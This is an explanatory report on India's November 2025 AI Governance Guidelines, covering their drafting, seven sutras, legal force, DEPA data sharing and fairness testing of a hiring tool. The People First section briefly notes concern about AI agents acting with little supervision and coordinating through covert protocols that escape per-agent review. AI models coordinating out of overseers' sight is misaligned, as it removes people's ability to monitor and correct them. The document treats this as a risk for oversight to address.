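# The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 and their seven sutras

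## What the guidelines are, who wrote them and what force they have

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a national framework for artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. They rest on seven principles called sutras (a Sanskrit word for short rules or aphorisms), which are meant to apply to every sector and every kind of AI technology. The guidelines are not binding, so any duty that carries a penalty comes from some other law.

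### From the advisory group to the release

The government took some time to settle on this approach. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating high-risk AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the government as swinging between hands-off and interventionist positions, which caused some confusion.

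Also in 2023, the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. That November the group formed a subcommittee to look for gaps in existing law and propose a governance framework. Its members included Debjani Ghosh, Sharad Sharma and Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from a research centre at the same institute, lists Ravindran as the subcommittee's chairman.

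MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025. It first asked for comments by 27 January but later extended the consultation to 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the website of the government's AI programme. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025), in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, complained that the draft relied on standards from richer countries. They also wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, so that a spell-checker would not face the same demands as biometric surveillance. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, asked the subcommittee to explain what it meant by AI, which the draft had deliberately left undefined.

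In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new drafting committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and Ghosh and Sharma also carried over from the subcommittee. The full membership, with affiliations from MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, was:

- Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras (chairman)
- Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal, MeitY
- Avinash Agarwal, Department of Telecommunications
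- Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, IndiaAI
- Kalika Bali, adviser to IndiaAI
- Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- Rahul Matthan, partner at the law firm Trilegal
- Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry

The launch announcement lists Bali as a researcher at Microsoft Research India. None of the affiliations is a consumer group, a civil-liberties group or a sectoral regulator such as the Reserve Bank of India, although the committee left enforcement to the sectoral regulators. Several members had already written about ideas the guidelines promote. The endnotes cite Mohanty on voluntary self-regulation, Ravindran and Agarwal on reporting AI incidents, and iSPIRT on building legal requirements into technology.

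Sood unveiled the finished text on 5 November 2025, about three and a half months before India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* noted that the timing gave the government a framework to present there.

### The seven sutras and their source

In the order of the guidelines, the sutras are:

1. **Trust is the Foundation.** Without trust in the technology, and in the people who build, supervise and use it, adoption will stall.
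2. **People First.** AI should empower people, and humans should keep final control as far as possible.
3. **Innovation over Restraint.** Where other things are equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. **Fairness and Equity.** AI should produce fair results and should not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. **Accountability.** Developers and deployers should stay visible and answer for their systems, according to their function, the risk and the care they took.
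6. **Understandable by Design.** Users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, so far as the technology allows.
7. **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.** Systems should have safeguards against harm, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

The drafting committee adapted this list from a report on AI in finance. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had set up a committee in December 2024 to develop a "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence", or FREE-AI. The FREE-AI report came out on 13 August 2025 with seven sutras and 26 recommendations. It was meant to guide banks, non-bank lenders and fintech firms, among others, according to Outlook Money's *RBI Panel Proposes Ethical AI Framework for Financial Sector*.

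The drafting committee said it had adapted the sutras from the financial sector to apply across sectors and to be technology-neutral. Banks and most lenders answer to the Reserve Bank, which can make a principle a condition of doing business. No single authority has that power across the wider economy, and the committee noted the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies.

The FREE-AI report appeared almost six months after the public consultation closed, so the 2,500 submissions dealt with a different list of principles.

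### What changed from the January 2025 draft

*MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) summarises each of the eight principles in the subcommittee's draft. The table pairs each principle with the closest sutra.

| Principle in the January 2025 draft | Nearest sutra | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Understandable by Design | Regulators join users as the audience; a limit of technical feasibility applies |
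| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility now varies with function, risk and due diligence |
| Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Gains environmental aims |
| Privacy and security | None | Dropped as a principle; some security remains under the safety sutra |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Largely kept |
| Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First | Human oversight stays; "do no harm" goes |
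| Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity | Innovation gains priority over caution; inclusion moves to fairness |
| Digital by design governance | None | Becomes a recommended method |
| None | Trust is the Foundation | New |

Of the changes from the draft, the removal of privacy is the most likely to mislead a reader who uses the sutras as a checklist. Under the draft, AI systems were to comply with data protection law and maintain users' privacy, but the word "privacy" does not appear in the committee's text of the seven sutras. It appears later in the guidelines, among the voluntary measures for industry and in the discussion of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The rules that would bring that Act into force were still pending when the guidelines were released. A system could satisfy all seven sutras as written and still have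 a data protection problem, so compliance with the Act needs a separate check.

"Do no harm" is not one of the seven sutras, although MeitY (2025) called it the "core principle" of the framework in its launch announcement and Sood said it defined the framework's spirit. The nearest wording is in the third sutra, under which innovators should reduce potential harm, and the seventh, under which designers should minimise the risk of harm. Both allow for some harm, which a strict rule against doing harm would not.

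The final guidelines also make harm less central than the subcommittee had. Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance* says the subcommittee made reducing harm the main aim of regulation. It treated innovation as part of that aim, because unclear law can stop people from innovating, which is also a harm. In the final text, innovation has its own sutra and takes priority when other considerations are equal. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) likewise described a shift from minimising risks to promoting innovation with guardrails. It also noted that much of the groundwork from NITI Aayog and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had been dropped.

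"Digital by design governance" meant using technology to regulate AI and to check that AI systems comply with the law. In a passage that Dadhich and colleagues quote, the subcommittee suggested giving everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent digital identity, so that their activities could be tracked and liability traced between them. Dadhich and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, because the consent records it was modelled on had not been designed for that purpose. The Centre for Internet & Society feared that a digital-first approach would shut out people without internet access. The drafting committee dropped the idea from the list of principles but kept much of it as "techno-legal" measures, meaning legal requirements built into the design of a system.

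The guidelines partly met other requests from the consultation. Their glossary defines an AI system in wording that matches the OECD's. They recommend that India develop its own risk classification but do not set out risk tiers. The committee did not explain which submissions led to which changes.

### How the document is laid out

The guidelines have four parts. Part 1 contains the sutras. Part 2 makes recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure (access to data and computing power), capacity building (training and public awareness), policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan that sorts tasks into short, medium and long term, without dates. Part 4 gives practical guidance, with six points for companies that develop or deploy AI and six for regulators. The first two pillars show that the purpose had widened since the January draft.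 Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* lists six recommendations from that draft, which all concern governance, and none is about supplying computing power or training the public.

Part 4 is often more useful than Part 1 for applying the sutras. It lists specific measures companies should take, such as providing a channel for complaints and publishing reports on the risk of harm, whereas each sutra is a few sentences long. Its guidance for regulators is to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they consider them necessary.

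### What legal force the guidelines have

The guidelines are not legally binding. They are a committee's recommendations, which MeitY published but did not issue as rules under any statute. Some of the wording can sound binding, such as the statement under the accountability pillar that complaint mechanisms should be mandatory, but this is advice to the government about what to require. The guidelines do not themselves oblige a company to have such a mechanism, though a separate law may.

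Only the existing laws that the committee cited are binding. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person may commit an offence under the Information Technology Act of 2000 or the criminal code of 2023. A company that advertises its AI service misleadingly can face action under the Consumer Protection Act. Organisations must report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours, and the committee read that duty as covering AI systems built into services such as cloud platforms.

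Existing regulators handle enforcement in their own fields. The committee said its approach was to govern the applications of AI and leave the underlying technology unregulated. If a bank uses a language model to screen loan applicants, the Reserve Bank supervises the lending. The firm that trained the model needs no licence to train it and has no dedicated AI regulator, but it still has to obey general laws such as those on copyright and personal data.

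The committee concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It said existing laws could deal with "many" of those risks, but called for an urgent review to find the gaps. One of its examples was the law against prenatal sex selection, which lawmakers wrote before AI models could read medical scans and perhaps reveal the sex of a foetus. Another was the Information Technology Act, whose category of "intermediary" covers telecom companies and cyber cafes but fits poorly with systems that generate content themselves.

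The committee also left several ways for its advice to become binding. Regulators could make voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured, and Parliament could amend existing statutes. The action plan lists new laws among its long-term tasks. The guidelines also mention that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months. When the guidelines were launched, MeitY was already consulting separately on an amendment that would require labels on AI-generated content on social media.

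Ravindran said at the launch that the committee called the text guidelines and not regulation because it did not want people to see it as "something that throttles AI adoption in India", according to LexisNexis. He added that the text was equally about enabling adoption. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act swiftly if an urgent need arose.

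The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote in The Wire that it had pressed MeitY for an enforceable, rights-based framework instead of one that relied mainly on voluntary ethics. By October 2026 the government's view had shifted, and the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported.

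## Applying the first three sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint

Because the sutras carry no penalties, they matter most where existing law leaves a firm or regulator a choice. The first three concern whether people can rely on an AI system, who has final authority over it, and how much caution to apply before releasing it. Their titles come unchanged from the Reserve Bank of India's 2025 report on AI in finance, the *FREE-AI Committee Report*. Four of that committee's eight members also sat on MeitY's drafting committee.

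### Trust is the Foundation

The operative words in the MeitY text are "Trust must be embedded across the value chain". The drafting committee named four places where this has to happen:

- the underlying technology
- the organisations that build the tools
- the institutions that supervise them
- the individuals who use them

The point about users concerns whether other people can trust them to behave responsibly. The list leaves out organisations that buy and use tools, such as hospitals, although the committee went on to apply the principle to deployment as well as development.

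The FREE-AI version is stricter. Outlook Money's *RBI releases framework for AI use in financial sector* summarises it as making trust "non-negotiable" and warning that AI should not erode trust in the financial system. On that wording, a bank could reject a profitable chatbot because its mistakes would damage confidence in the bank. The drafting committee omitted that warning and treated trust as a means to wider adoption, writing that without it the benefits of AI "will not be realised at scale".

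A firm could raise trust by advertising, so a decision-maker needs evidence that the system deserves it. A hospital that wants software to flag tuberculosis on chest X-rays, for example, should ask for test results on patients like its own. Because a high accuracy score is evidence only about the technology, the hospital should also ask for a named company that will fix faults. It should find out which authority supervises this use, and whether that authority has staff who can judge the software. The committee admitted that officials and regulators often lack the technical grounding for this. The hospital also has to train its radiographers in what the software misses.

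### DEPA for AI Training

The committee's main example of trust built into technology is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission. In its original form, a person applying for a loan lets their bank send their account records to a lender. A consent token, a digital record of the permission, sets out the purpose, the duration and the data covered. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*, the weakness is that neither the person nor the bank can then see what the lender does with the records. iSPIRT is an interested party because it helped design DEPA and its co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the drafting committee.

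DEPA for AI Training adapts the idea to the development of models. iSPIRT describes how it would work for three drug companies that each have trial data on the same rare disease, but too few patients to train a good model alone:

1. The companies sign electronic contracts that set out what each contributes and which uses they permit.
2. Each company uploads its encrypted data to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it.
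3. The clean room decrypts the data only after security and compliance checks succeed.
4. The model trains on the combined data. A technique called differential privacy limits the chance that someone could use the model to identify a patient.
5. Only the trained model and the logs leave the clean room, and auditors can inspect the logs.

Consent plays a smaller part here than in the loan example. The patients had agreed to share data only with the company running their trial, and many could not be contacted again. Contracts between the companies therefore serve many of the functions that consent tokens served in the loan example.

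iSPIRT's later post, *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, defended this with figures from a Canadian stroke registry that required patients to opt in. Among patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, against 21.7% of those who did not, so the registry badly under-represented the sickest people. This is a good reason not to make individual consent the only safeguard, but it does not give a company legal permission to use the data. The drafting committee read the Digital Personal Data Protection Act as governing training on personal data without consent, and iSPIRT accepts that consent must stay where the law requires it.

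MeitY's committee named two drawbacks of DEPA. Its privacy techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, so a hospital might have to accept a less accurate diagnostic model for better patient privacy. DEPA also has only a limited role once training ends. A lender could train a credit model with excellent privacy protection and still use it to turn away applicants from one community. The committee therefore wanted bias audits, transparency frameworks and rules for sensitive sectors alongside DEPA.

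Consent is also hard to withdraw once a model has been trained on a person's data. A person can cut off a lender's access to a bank statement, but the influence of one record on a trained model is spread across billions of numbers. iSPIRT calls removing that influence, known as "machine unlearning", an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the model from scratch. The guidelines list machine unlearning among the techniques companies should explore, but a company should not rely on that to promise users that it can remove their data from a model.

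On 31 October 2026 MeitY launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training, with support from iSPIRT. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) described a combination of contractual permissions, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards. The handbook also covers tracking where data came from and how developers used it. Sood said at the launch that under DEPA "the model travels to the data", as webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reported. In iSPIRT's drug example, however, the companies send encrypted data to the clean room. An institution thinking of taking part should ask where the clean room is and who runs it.

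*India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) called the scheme a draft framework, with pilots planned in finance and healthcare. iSPIRT also describes the handbook as a draft for discussion. It says critics have objected that the handbook serves institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose data they use. iSPIRT replies that "data collaboratives" could bargain for those people and share the proceeds, but institutions have yet to set up the arrangements this would require.

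A related system, for running models on private data, is already in use. iSPIRT reported that the system handled more than two million queries between a bank and a fintech firm in its first two weeks. Each query checked only whether a customer of the fintech firm already had an account at the bank. This is useful evidence that clean rooms can work at scale, though training a model on pooled medical records is much harder.

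### People First

Under the second sutra, "humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". The MeitY text adds that human oversight is essential for accountability, but it does not identify which human should have control. In a hospital, this could be the doctor, the manager who bought the system or the patient, and they may want different things.

Mondaq's *RBI releases report on responsible and ethical enablement of AI* gives the FREE-AI version of People First as "Final authority should vest with humans". Mondaq's *FREE-AI Committee Report* adds that people should know when a firm is using AI. Neither summary includes a qualifier like "as far as possible". The drafting committee put disclosure under the sixth sutra, Understandable by Design, rather than in its version of People First. A check against People First alone could therefore miss that a customer does not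 know a machine made the decision.

The guidelines discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that develop in ways people cannot fully predict or contain. They recommend that, "where appropriate", a human should be able to review, override or supplement an output at critical decision points, before it causes harm. The reviewer therefore needs enough time to act, enough information to disagree, and the authority to change the result. A bank employee who has to confirm 500 loan refusals an hour has little control over them, because there is too little time to review each one.

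The glossary defines "human in the loop" as using human expertise, particularly in training and deployment, to improve a system's performance and reliability. This definition is a poor guide to human oversight because a company could meet it by hiring people to label data, without giving anyone the power to stop a harmful output.

The committee cites fast algorithmic trading as a case where direct oversight does not work. A program can place thousands of orders before a person has read the first one. The committee suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and system-level constraints instead. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move past a set limit, an automated check can reject an unusually large order, and a constraint can cap the total amount at risk. People still exercise control by setting the limits and deciding whether trading should restart.

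Firms could stretch this exception. A lender that approves loans in ten seconds might say that no human can review them in time. But the lender chose that speed, and it could hold back refusals for review without giving up the business. The guidelines do not say whether a firm may rely on a limit it created. A sensible reading of "possible" would require the firm to show why the activity cannot work at a slower pace.

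The committee also wanted monitoring, audit trails and reporting protocols, especially in critical sectors. It was concerned about AI agents, which act with little supervision, and about systems that might coordinate through covert protocols. Reviewing each agent's output separately could miss such coordination, so the logs need to cover what the agents send to each other.

In February 2026 the government published an explainer that reworded this sutra to say that humans should "retain meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible", with effective human oversight in support, according to MeitY. The new wording is weaker in one respect, because "final" control means that a human can overrule the system, whereas a firm could argue that it has "meaningful" control because it sets the system's goals and watches the results. But it is also more demanding, since an employee who approves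 everything without reading it has final control but hardly meaningful control.

The change does not affect anyone's legal duties because neither document is binding. The explainer summarises the guidelines and is not presented as an amendment, so the November 2025 wording is the one to apply. The safest course is to satisfy both by giving a named person the power to overrule the system and the means to use that power well.

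### Innovation over Restraint

The third sutra ends with its operative sentence: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Earlier in the passage, MeitY's committee said innovation should aim to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm. A product whose developer has made no effort to reduce harm is therefore not responsible innovation and gets no priority.

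The phrase "all other things being equal" makes the sentence a tie-breaker. Suppose a regulator must either require approval before an app that assesses patients' symptoms is released, or require the developer to publish test results and fix faults. If about ten users in 10,000 would get dangerous advice under either rule, the expected harms are comparable, and the regulator should choose publication because it gets the app to patients sooner. If approval would cut the number to two, the tie-breaker does not apply. The regulator has to weigh the eight cases prevented per 10,000 users against the harm to patients who would go without the app during the delay.

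Read this way, the sutra will seldom settle whether to allow a dangerous product, because people usually propose restraint when they expect it to reduce harm. It is more useful for choosing between safeguards that work about equally well. The explainer's list of key takeaways omits this limit and describes the guidelines only as prioritising innovation over restraint, although the full sentence appears further down.

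The FREE-AI report, from a Reserve Bank of India committee, shows how the preference for innovation works in finance. It recommends lighter compliance for AI that helps people without access to finance, such as models for loans under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees). Lenders would still have to meet basic standards of fairness and accountability. The Reserve Bank can relax some of its rules for banks and keep the rest, but other sectors may have no such rules, so the same preference could leave a product with very little oversight.

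The guidelines do not specify who has to show that the harms are comparable. Some passages, such as the call for a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, put the burden on the regulator. Others suggest it falls on the firm, which should publish reports on the risk of harm and demonstrate legal compliance when an agency asks. It would be better if whoever relies on the tie-breaker supplied the evidence. This will usually be the developer, which has the test results and can run more tests.

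Uncertain harm is harder to deal with, because a lack of evidence does not show that two options are equally safe. The committee generally preferred to let firms try things and learn from the results. It recommended regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under controlled conditions with some legal immunity, provided they publish what they tested and which risks they saw. This approach suits harms that a firm can detect early and reverse. If the possible harm is permanent, a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence before release.

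Part 4 of the guidelines advises regulators to give priority to cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". Because this includes threats, regulators need not wait until someone is hurt. They should avoid compliance-heavy requirements such as licences and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary". They should also choose the most useful, relevant and least burdensome instrument for the objective, from industry codes and technical standards to advisories and binding rules. Under this advice, an industry code that fails to achieve the objective is not a valid choice, even if it is the least burdensome option.

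### A worked example: AI that reads pregnancy scans

The committee named the law against prenatal sex selection, the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, as one of the gaps. A health regulator might, for example, be considering software that examines pregnancy scans for signs of abnormal growth. The software could help clinics with few specialists, but it may also be able to tell the sex of the foetus. The regulator would have three options.

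| Option | Trust is the Foundation | People First | Innovation over Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the developer warns clinics that the software could reveal sex | Informs the regulator, but depends on every user behaving well | Leaves the decision with staff who may want to misuse the software | Lightest burden, but does not prevent the harm |
| Technical block: the software cannot report or reveal sex | Strong if independent testers can confirm that it works | Doctors keep control of the diagnosis but lose one output | Keeps most of the medical benefit |
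| Prior approval: nobody may sell the software until the regulator clears it | Strong if the regulator has the skills to test it | An official makes a decision before any patient is exposed | Heaviest burden, so the regulator must show that it is necessary |

Disclosure fails because the likely wrongdoer is a person with access to the software, and a warning label could even draw attention to the feature. Human oversight, which usually protects against a machine's mistakes, would here give the final say to someone who might sell the information.

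A technical block fits better. MeitY's committee recommended techno-legal measures where there is a clear regulatory objective and a likely benefit to many people, and both conditions hold here. Hiding the word "male" or "female" would not be enough, because other outputs might reveal the sex. A regulator could ask testers to run the software on scans where they already know the sex and check whether someone who sees all the outputs can guess it more often than chance. If the law permits doctors to identify sex for a medical reason, the regulator would also have to decide who can lift the block and how the software records each time they do.

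A clinic could get around the block by copying the scan and running it through another model, so the regulator would still need to enforce the law against clinics.

The tie-breaker favours the block over prior approval if tests show that the two would prevent about the same amount of misuse. It does not favour releasing the software without a block, because the expected harm is greater and a family cannot undo a sex-selective abortion. If the developer cannot show that its block works, approval becomes necessary, and the regulator should limit it to software that reads pregnancy scans. The regulator needs legal power to impose either requirement, and if the Act does not provide it, Parliament has to amend the Act, because the sutras cannot grant that power.

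### The dispute over priority for innovation

The Internet Freedom Foundation's call for an enforceable, rights-based framework addressed the guidelines as a whole, but it is especially relevant to the third sutra. A regulator who compares overall benefits and harms can decide that a product is worthwhile even though it seriously harms a few people. An enforceable right would let those people object, whatever the total benefit. The third sutra gives them no such right, and the fairness sutra isn't binding either.

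A rule that puts innovation before restraint matters only when innovation and safety conflict. The introduction to the guidelines calls the two "seemingly competing but in fact complementary interests", and RBI's committee took the same view. They often are complementary, since people are more likely to use software they trust, but that does not justify the rule in cases where they conflict.

The junior IT minister Jitin Prasada said in a statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sectoral regulators would remain responsible for enforcement (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). He also said that the guidelines relied on existing laws and introduced no new statutory mechanisms such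 as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

This answers the criticism only where an existing law already restricts the system. The guidelines have no risk tiers, so a regulator also has no list of high-risk systems to consult. The pregnancy-scan software shows the problem, because the committee named it as a case where the existing law needed review.

A new AI law could close gaps of this kind, but the government has not yet published its proposals. Vaishnaw said on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper would come out within a month. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

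## Applying the other four sutras: fairness, accountability, understandability, safety

An invented example can show how the remaining sutras work. An employer buys an AI tool that reads job applications and picks people for interview. The firm that built the tool is the developer, and the employer is the deployer. The tool shortlists 600 of the 2,000 applicants without a disability (30%) and 36 of the 200 with a disability (18%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.60. At an equal rate, the tool would have shortlisted 60 disabled applicants, 24 more than it did.

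### Fairness and Equity

Under the fourth sutra, AI systems should be "designed and tested" so that their outcomes are fair and do not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. The FREE-AI report, from RBI's committee, has a similar sutra that also aims at access to financial services. MeitY's committee widened that aim to inclusive development.

The guidelines call for testing but do not set a metric or say how large a gap is too large. The MeitY text's glossary defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" and fairness as freedom from "harmful" bias or discrimination. An employer could therefore admit the gap and argue that it is harmless because the job needs a certain skill. The government's February 2026 explainer makes that argument harder because it includes "unequal outcomes" among the risks to reduce.

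The employer should first check whether chance could explain the gap. That is unlikely here, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 18 percentage points. The employer should then look for causes. The tool may mark down career breaks, which are more common among people who have had long medical treatment, or it may use a timed test that takes longer with a screen reader. Deleting the disability field from the data would fix neither problem.

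The developer should test the tool on applications from disabled people and give buyers the results. The employer should then run the tool on its own past applications before relying on it, because its applicants may differ from those in the developer's test data.

### What the telecom fairness standard adds

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of India's telecom department, has published a voluntary standard for assessing fairness. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

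1. The assessor uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low.
2. The assessor chooses fairness metrics that suit the use and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system on different groups and in different scenarios.

The size of the measured gap depends on the metric. Statistical parity difference is the gap between the two shortlisting rates, here 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among suitable applicants only. Suppose that half of each group is suitable and that everyone the tool shortlisted is suitable. The tool then picked 600 of 1,000 suitable applicants without a disability (60%) and 36 of 100 with a disability (36%), a difference of 0.24. This metric is more informative, but someone has to judge who is suitable without relying on the tool.

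The standard also combines metrics into a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as disability or sex, and an overall Fairness Score. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, give the formulas in a paper on an open-source tool that implements the standard:

- Bias Index = √[(1/n) Σ(M − M′)²], where M is the measured value of each of n metrics and M′ is its reference value.
- Fairness Score = 1 − √[(1/m) Σ(Bias Index)²], where m is the number of protected attributes.

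A score near 1 indicates little bias. The hiring tool has a Bias Index of 0.12 and a Fairness Score of 0.88 when statistical parity difference is the only metric and the reference value is zero. Adding a second metric, the ratio of the two rates minus one (0.67), lowers the score to 0.52. If the assessor also tests for bias by sex and finds no gap, the score rises to 0.66, although nothing has improved for disabled applicants. An employer should therefore ask for the separate metrics behind any score.

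Two details of the software could mislead a user. It divides the advantaged group's rate by the disadvantaged group's, so the hiring example gets a ratio of 1.67, which would pass a rule requiring at least 0.8, instead of 0.60, which would fail. The software also takes its reference values from a "fair" baseline model, whereas Agarwal and colleagues describe a comparison with ideal values. When Prakash and colleagues tried the tool on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending, their baseline had a statistical parity difference of 0.187, worse than the 0.106 of a model they had built to show racial bias. Using zero as the reference avoids treating a flawed model as the ideal.

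The standard was designed for tabular data and for models trained on labelled examples, which seriously limits its use for a tool that reads CVs with a language model. The employer can still compare shortlisting rates, but it needs other tests to find the cause of any difference. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding several tests for text, including one that swaps gendered words and checks whether the results change. An employer could similarly add a disability sports award to a CV and see whether the score falls. Avinash Agarwal co-authored both papers and sat on MeitY's drafting committee, so neither paper is an outside assessment of the standard.

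A second standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), was still a draft when the guidelines came out. The draft is identical to an international technical report and was open for comment until 30 November 2025.

### Which gaps the law covers

An annexure to the guidelines lists four statutes that may apply to discrimination by AI recruitment tools:

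- the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016
- the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019
- the Code on Wages, 2019
- the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989

Disability is clearly on the list. The 0.60 ratio is a good reason to investigate and take legal advice, but it does not prove that the employer broke the 2016 Act.

Suppose the tool shortlisted 30% of urban applicants and 18% of rural ones. None of the four statutes is about where a person lives. One of them, a law against atrocities, might become relevant if the rural gap turned out to be a caste or tribal gap, and Prakash and colleagues warn that caste, region and economic background can act as proxies for bias in Indian data. But that law is poorly suited to a statistical difference in shortlisting. The annexure is only illustrative, so other laws may apply.

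The fourth sutra covers the rural gap because it protects "anyone". An employer that checks only the groups in the annexure would miss it.

### Accountability

The fifth sutra says that developers and deployers should "remain visible and accountable", and assigns responsibility based on function, risk of harm and due diligence. RBI's committee instead makes the organisation deploying AI fully accountable for the results, however automated the system is. A bank that used the hiring tool could not avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Under the MeitY version, an employer could argue that the developer is partly responsible.

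MeitY's committee called its approach graded liability. The risk in the hiring example is serious, because the committee cited decisions about future employment as a case where bias can deprive someone of a livelihood. Each firm's share of the liability would then depend on its function and the care it took, perhaps as follows.

| What happened | Developer's share | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|
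| The developer's tests showed the gap, and it hid them from buyers | Most | Small, if the employer asked for results and ran its own checks |
| The developer warned against using the timed test, and the employer used it anyway | Small | Most |
| The employer added a rule rejecting anyone with a one-year career break | Small, unless the developer recommended the rule | Most |
| Both tested carefully, and the gap appeared only in live use | Depends on how quickly it corrects the tool | Depends on how quickly it stops relying on the tool |

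The last case is the hardest because both firms took care and so might face reduced liability, yet about 24 people still lost the chance of an interview. RBI's committee separated compensation from punishment. A bank must always compensate its customers for losses, but its supervisor may be lenient about a first failure if the bank had proper safeguards and fixed the fault. This leniency does not extend to repeated breaches or gross negligence. MeitY's committee noted the tolerance for first failures but left out the guarantee of compensation, which anyone applying the idea to another sector should restore.

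Graded liability is also a recommendation, not yet a rule that a court would apply. The February explainer acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how to divide liability among developers, deployers and end-users. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026), a law firm paper, likewise lists poor recognition of the different participants in the AI value chain among the framework's limitations.

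Courts elsewhere sometimes divide blame by percentage. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta 70% and Google 30% responsible for a young woman's depression and anxiety after she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child, ThePrint reported in an article on a paper from IIT Madras. According to the paper, Indian consumer law instead focuses on the contract for a product and how the product performs. A rejected applicant has usually bought nothing from either firm, so that law is unlikely to help much.

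Until the law is clearer, the contract between the two firms matters a great deal. The employer should use it to secure test results, notice of changes to the model, access to logs and a promise to fix faults. The contract can settle which firm pays, but it cannot take away an applicant's legal rights.

### Why online immunity may not apply

A developer might hope for protection under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. This section exempts an online intermediary from liability for unlawful third-party content if the intermediary does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. A website that merely displays an employer's job advertisement could qualify.

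The hiring tool does more than that if it also writes a summary of each applicant. Suppose it describes someone who uses a speech device as a "poor communicator". The system composed those words, not the applicant or the employer, even if the developer could reply that the employer's request started the process. MeitY's committee thought that systems that create or alter content would often fall outside this protection, and recommended amending the Act to settle the matter.

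If a developer lost immunity, the applicant would still have to show that the developer broke a law to hold it liable. The immunity concerns content, so it would be of little use to an employer defending its own decision to reject someone.

### The steps for industry

Part 4 of the guidelines turns accountability into a list of tasks for developers and deployers. For the hiring tool, the main ones would be:

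1. **Comply with the law.** The employer checks disability, employment and data protection law before using the tool, and keeps records so that it can demonstrate compliance if an agency asks.
2. **Adopt voluntary measures.** The developer could follow the TEC standard, and the employer could commit to publishing its shortlisting rates.
3. **Set up a complaints channel.** Applicants should be able to find it easily, use it in several languages and formats, and get an answer within a reasonable time. They should not have to fear retaliation, such as exclusion from future vacancies. The employer should pass on what it learns to the developer.
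4. **Publish transparency reports.** These should assess the risk of harm in Indian conditions. Firms can give sensitive or proprietary details to the regulator in confidence.

Companies should also explore technical measures such as automated bias detection. For the hiring tool, this could be software that recalculates shortlisting rates after every batch of applications.

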